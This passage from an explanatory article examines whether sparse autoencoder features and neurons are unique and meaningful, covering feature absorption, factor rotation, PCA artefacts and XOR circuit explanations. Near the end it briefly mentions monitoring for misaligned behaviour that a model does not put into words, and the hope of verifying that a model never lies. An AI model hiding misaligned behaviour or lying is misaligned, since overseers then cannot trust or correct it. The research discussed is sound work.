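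Choosing the best unit also favours large dictionaries, which offer more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that matching scores for image concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even when the SAEs were untrained. Testing on separate data, as Peng and colleagues did, doesn't fully remove this advantage. Having more candidates is unlikely to explain a unit that detects over 90% of the words in each group, but it could account for part of the rise in average scores.

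### How many active units?

The number of active units may explain much of the conflict with Leask and colleagues' results. They used the same sparsity penalty for all their GPT-2 SAEs. The dictionary grew 128-fold, but the average number of active units rose only from 35 to 44. If splitting comes from allowing too few active units, their larger SAEs would have been especially prone to it. They didn't test whether the combinations disappear when more units are allowed to be active.

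*Sparse but Wrong* shows why reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many units should be active. In a test with 50 known features, 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active units reached an error of 2.73 with atoms that mixed features, while the true atoms under the same limit had an error of 4.88. With a limit of 11, the SAE learned the true features, and with a limit of 18, some units mixed features but many were still correct. The average absolute cosine between atoms was lowest at the right limit, which suggests a way to find that limit without knowing the features. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too few active units.

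The results of Peng and colleagues fit this pattern. Among the atoms they selected for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 units to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. But the larger SAE also had twice as many active units, so either difference could have caused the drop.

The two groups also disagree about which dictionary is more basic. Leask and colleagues describe the units of a large SAE as combinations of simpler parts, which resemble the units of a smaller SAE. Peng and colleagues instead describe a unit for "transform" in a 4,096-unit SAE as a mixture of several units from their largest SAE, including ones for the word itself, the Transformers films and toys, and electrical transformers. Being able to write one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic.

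The cut-off of 0.7 may make features look more persistent than they are. In the SAE with 2,048 units, the atom for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. If the largest SAE's two atoms are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the two SAEs' "ab" atoms is about 0.85, so they count as a match even though the smaller SAE's unit has absorbed the parent. A hedged atom can also count as a match. In the earlier example with one unit, a parent and a child, the atom was only 13 degrees from the parent, a cosine of 0.97. So a small dictionary can recover the common features in the theory's sense and still mix in some of their correlated neighbours.

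The cosine similarity that best separates new units from familiar ones also varies between models. Leask and colleagues found that it was about 0.4 on Gemma 2 2B, not 0.7.

Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas most SAEs for language models describe the activations at a single token, which the model also uses to predict the next token. Features may be easier to separate in one case than in the other. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next. Chanin and colleagues have studied such activations, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not seem to be enough to prevent absorption.

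### Order in the data and order in the loss

The order in this theory comes from the data. The loss doesn't assign positions to units, and one can find the order after training by sorting the units by how often they are active. Sorting doesn't change the units, so it can't create the merged atoms that sometimes score better under a nested objective, and it can't repair faulty units. For example, a parent that has lost half its inputs to absorption will appear too far down the list. The order also depends on the dataset, since a feature that is common in Wikipedia may be rare elsewhere, even if its atom is the same.

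The Ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues imposes its order during training, and that order depends on how much squared error each atom removes, not just on how common it is.

If the best small dictionary were always part of the best larger one, as with principal components, imposing an order would not make the dictionaries worse. The recovery principle supports this condition only for atoms that are much more common than everything the small dictionary leaves out. In the tests on embedding models, around 30% of the atoms in the 4,096-unit SAEs did not persist. A separately trained larger SAE can replace these atoms, but a nested SAE has to use the same early atoms for the short prefix and the full code. This may be one reason nesting hasn't made features more consistent on Pythia-160M. For that model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency score between seeds of 0.71 for Matryoshka SAEs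 and 0.84 for TopK SAEs with the same number of active units.

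## What can be concluded from a single learned feature?

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder are often interested in one unit rather than the whole dictionary. For example, they find a unit that responds to legal language and conclude that the network represents legal language. This conclusion combines several claims, not all of which require the units to be well-defined. The table shows which claims still hold if we replace the trained autoencoder with another with the same loss.

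| Claim about | Relabelled units | Mixed units | A rival set of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction quality | holds | holds | holds |
| The subspace that the atoms span | holds | holds | can fail |
| The set of features | holds | fails | fails |
| One unit's meaning | holds after matching | generally fails | holds only if the rival has the same unit |
| The number of features | holds | holds in total, but not for the number active on an input | can fail |
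| The effect of removing one unit | holds, unless "on" and "off" have swapped | generally fails | can fail |

The earlier example of colours and shapes illustrates the last column. The four atoms for colours and shapes span four dimensions, but the four atoms for their combinations span only three, because red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square. When the codes could have either sign, three atoms were enough to reconstruct every input. The researcher also chooses the number of units, so that number is poor evidence of how many features the data contain.

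The exception in the last row applies to restricted Boltzmann machines, for example. Removing a unit means setting it to zero. This removes a stroke from the picture if zero means that the stroke is absent, but adds the stroke if the unit's two states have been swapped so that zero means it is present.

### Removing one unit

Researchers often remove a unit to test whether its feature matters to the network. Take the two equivalent linear autoencoders from earlier, and leave out the third coordinate, which neither of them keeps. For the input $(2, 1)$, the first has the code $(2, 1)$ and the decoder columns $e_1$ and $e_2$. The second has the code $(3, 1)$ and the columns $e_1$ and $e_2 - e_1$. Both reconstruct $(2, 1)$ exactly. If we now remove unit 2, the reconstructions are

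$$2e_1 + 0\,e_2 = (2, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3e_1 + 0\,(e_2 - e_1) = (3, 0).$$

Unit 2 has the value $x_2$ in both models, but in the second model removing it also changes the first coordinate. Removing both units gives $(0, 0)$ in either model, so the effect of removing a whole group of mixed units is well-defined even when the effect of removing one of them is not.

Both results are correct, because each describes the effect of subtracting a particular vector, $e_2$ or $e_2 - e_1$. The reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either vector, but the rest of the network may. If later layers use $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, removing unit 2 in the first model changes only one of the quantities they use, while removing it in the second model also raises $x_1$ from 2 to 3. If later layers instead use $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$, removing unit 2 in the second model changes only $x_2$ and leaves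 the sum at 3, while removing it in the first model also lowers the sum to 2.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends three such tests. A feature is necessary if removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the concept's behaviour, and specific if its effects match the concept and nothing else. In the example, both versions of unit 2 pass the first two tests for $x_2$, because removing the unit sets $x_2$ to zero and activating it alone produces $x_2$. Only the specificity test distinguishes them, and its result depends on what the later layers do.

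### Units that are unique but not meaningful

Even if every training run returned the same units, they could be unique because of a convention. Principal components, for example, are unique because PCA chooses perpendicular directions of greatest variance. The causes behind the data may not follow this rule, and a different rule can select different units that are just as unique.

Factor analysis has had this problem for about a century. It explains the correlations between many measurements by a few unobserved factors, and a loading is the strength with which a factor influences a measurement. Suppose people take two verbal and two numerical tests. Two uncorrelated factors could then have either of these sets of loadings:

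| Test | Verbal factor | Numerical factor | or: general factor | contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Each numerical test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. Both sets give the same correlations, 0.68 between tests of the same kind and 0.32 between tests of different kinds, because the second set is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Giving the same tests to more people wouldn't help us choose between the two sets.

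Researchers choose a rotation by convention. One rule makes the first factor explain as much variance as possible, which gives the general factor. Varimax, a popular rule, favours loadings that are either large or close to zero, which gives the verbal and numerical factors. Each rule gives one answer up to order and sign, but the first suggests a general ability and the second suggests two separate ones.

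In population genetics, unique components misled people about history. Since the late 1970s, geneticists had mapped the principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the smooth gradients on the maps as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that such patterns can arise without any particular migration. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a commentary on their paper, explains that the components become sine and cosine waves whenever covariance decreases with distance.

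Four villages in a row are enough to see this. Suppose that a genetic measurement has a variance of 1 in each village, and that its correlation between villages is 0.8 for neighbours, 0.6 at two steps and 0.4 at three. The principal components are then as follows, with the largest weight in each scaled to 1:

| Component | Variance | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
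| 1 | 3.01 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.41 | −1 | 1 | −0.41 |

The first component is nearly flat, and the others are waves of increasing frequency. The example assumes only that nearby villages are more alike, and it would be the same if we numbered the villages from the other end. Yet on a map, the second component would look like the trace of a population that had spread from one end of the row. All four variances are distinct, so with enough data everyone would find the same components, up to sign.

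*Sines of expansion* adds that the result doesn't rule out real expansions, but makes component maps a poor way to detect them. The components are still useful for correcting studies of genes and disease for population differences, which doesn't require any single component to correspond to a historical event. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built the effect of distance into the model, so the remaining patterns are better evidence of other processes.

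Sparse autoencoders also depend on conventions, such as the number of units, the limit on how many can be active, and the weights of any nested losses. Two runs with the same settings can both learn a unit that mixes correlated features (hedging) or absorbs another feature, just as two genetic studies can both find a wave pattern that comes from their shared method.

### The network's own neurons

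A language model also has its own hidden units. Each layer contains a feedforward network with thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its value times one fixed vector to the activations that later layers use. So a neuron, like an SAE feature, consists of a direction and the inputs that activate it. But researchers can find neurons without training a second model, and two teams that download the same network get the same neurons in the same order.

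Having fixed weights isn't enough to make units meaningful, because the units of a trained linear autoencoder are also fixed, and one could still replace them with any invertible mixture. Neurons resist mixing because each has its own nonlinear function. In many current models, a neuron's value is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. We can reverse the signs of $u$ and of the neuron's output vector together, or double one and halve the other, and the network's output stays the same. Mixing two neurons generally changes it.

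This removes the ambiguity that comes from retraining the dictionary, but not the ambiguity that comes from retraining the network. Godfrey and colleagues found that a retrained network's neurons can differ by more than order and scale. This matters for someone who wants to use the neurons to learn about the data, but not for someone who wants to understand a particular model, because they are studying the result of that training run.

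Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was that networks with too few neurons make unrelated concepts share a neuron wherever they don't interfere. Many groupings would then work almost equally well, so knowing which concepts share a neuron would reveal very little. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this mostly doesn't happen and that neurons usually grow by adding related meanings. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

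In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, so they are only a rough guide.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although the questions seem unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could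 still contribute different concepts at different times.

They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Removing one neuron therefore has a well-defined but often small effect, and a small effect doesn't show that the neuron is unrelated to the fact.

It is less clear how simple the whole picture becomes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated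 roles.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction of a large model may involve a very large number of them.

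### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Even when the units are fixed, what they do can have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 parts of it that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each part had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

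They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 assignments of neurons to values that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

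As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one, but training the network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number. Apart from noise, these networks receive only four different inputs, so many explanations can agree on all of them. Language models receive far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

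They describe two responses. The first is to look for stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. The second is to accept several explanations, provided that they predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. Physicists do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

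Recent work on safety fits the practical view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results hold whether or not another set of units would do equally well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely towards present-day safety work, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey gives mainly practical reasons, so the shift is not evidence that a unique decomposition doesn't exist.

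The weakness of the practical view is that tests cover only some cases. The two autoencoders above produce the same reconstruction for every input, but their outputs differ once we remove a unit. If equally successful explanations make different predictions about untested cases, it matters which one is right. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern about neurons, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations.

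Some researchers had hoped to list every feature of a model and then verify, for example, that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to assume a unique list exists. Because two SAE runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as just one useful way to divide up the activations. They also suggest why there might be no unique list. If a network represents something along a curved surface, an SAE has to approximate the surface with straight pieces, and different runs may cut it up differently.

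On this view, a researcher can still claim that a feature is present. If a description of a unit predicts the unit's activations on new text, the model's activations contain that pattern, even if no other training run learns the same unit. Claims that a feature is absent are much weaker, because a dictionary without a unit for deception may have missed that feature.

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, at least for some uses. They argue that if two SAEs point to different mechanisms, these "surely cannot both be correct". That is right if each dictionary is supposed to be the complete list of true features. But a dictionary of colours and shapes can describe the same data as accurately as a dictionary of their combinations. Song and colleagues argue, more practically, that consistent features help research to accumulate. Another team can't easily check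 a finding about a unit if the unit disappears when they retrain the SAE.

However, more consistent features are not necessarily more useful. Nelson and colleagues got their most consistent SAEs on Pythia-160M by allowing negative codes, but these scored slightly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on several standard tests. In a test that removes units to eliminate a misleading correlation from a classifier, they scored 0.33 and the TopK SAEs scored 0.38. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK, because a zero code there clearly means that a concept is absent. One can also make runs agree just by starting them from the same weights. It is therefore sensible to require agreement before claiming that the data determine a feature, but agreement is a poor target to optimise, and a feature that demonstrably works can be used without it.

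### How to check a feature

The most direct check is to train the SAE several times, changing the order of the data as well as the initial weights. One extra run is weak evidence, since a feature that recurs in half of all runs has an even chance of appearing in it. Such a feature has only about a 3% chance of appearing in all of five extra runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds along with the reconstruction error. It also warns that if the difference between two types of SAE is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same type, one can't confidently attribute it to the type.

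A researcher should base claims about what the data determine only on features whose atoms and activations both match across runs. Features without a match are still worth investigating, but as properties of one particular dictionary.

If a feature has no match in another run, the subspace it spans with related features may still recur. To check, we can take a small group of related atoms from each run, replace each group with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, and use these as the columns of two matrices $Q$ and $Q'$. The singular values of $Q^{\top}Q'$ are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. For example, $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have a cosine of only 0.71 with the atoms $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, but both singular values are 1 because the two pairs span the same plane. In that case, it is better to interpret, remove or change the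 whole plane rather than a single atom.

The groups have to be small compared with the number of dimensions. For two random subspaces of dimension $r$ in $n$ dimensions, the average squared cosine is $r/n$. In 768 dimensions, that is about 0.01 for groups of 10 atoms but 0.52 for groups of 400, so large groups overlap considerably by chance.

Interventions should use the matched unit from every run. If removing it has the same effect each time, including the same side effects, the result probably doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. Removing a random direction of similar size shows how much damage any change of that kind does. An SAE trained on a network with random weights is another useful control, because its scores can't reflect anything the network has learned.

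*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that supervised methods may be more reliable than an SAE when a researcher already has a concept in mind. A common choice is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples. With an L2 penalty, standard logistic regression has exactly one best solution for given data, so the random seed has no effect once training has converged. The direction it finds can still include other things that tend to occur with the concept, and it needs the same intervention tests. But if such a classifier works well on new examples and the SAE has no matching unit, the concept is present in the activations and the SAE has missed it or spread it over several units.
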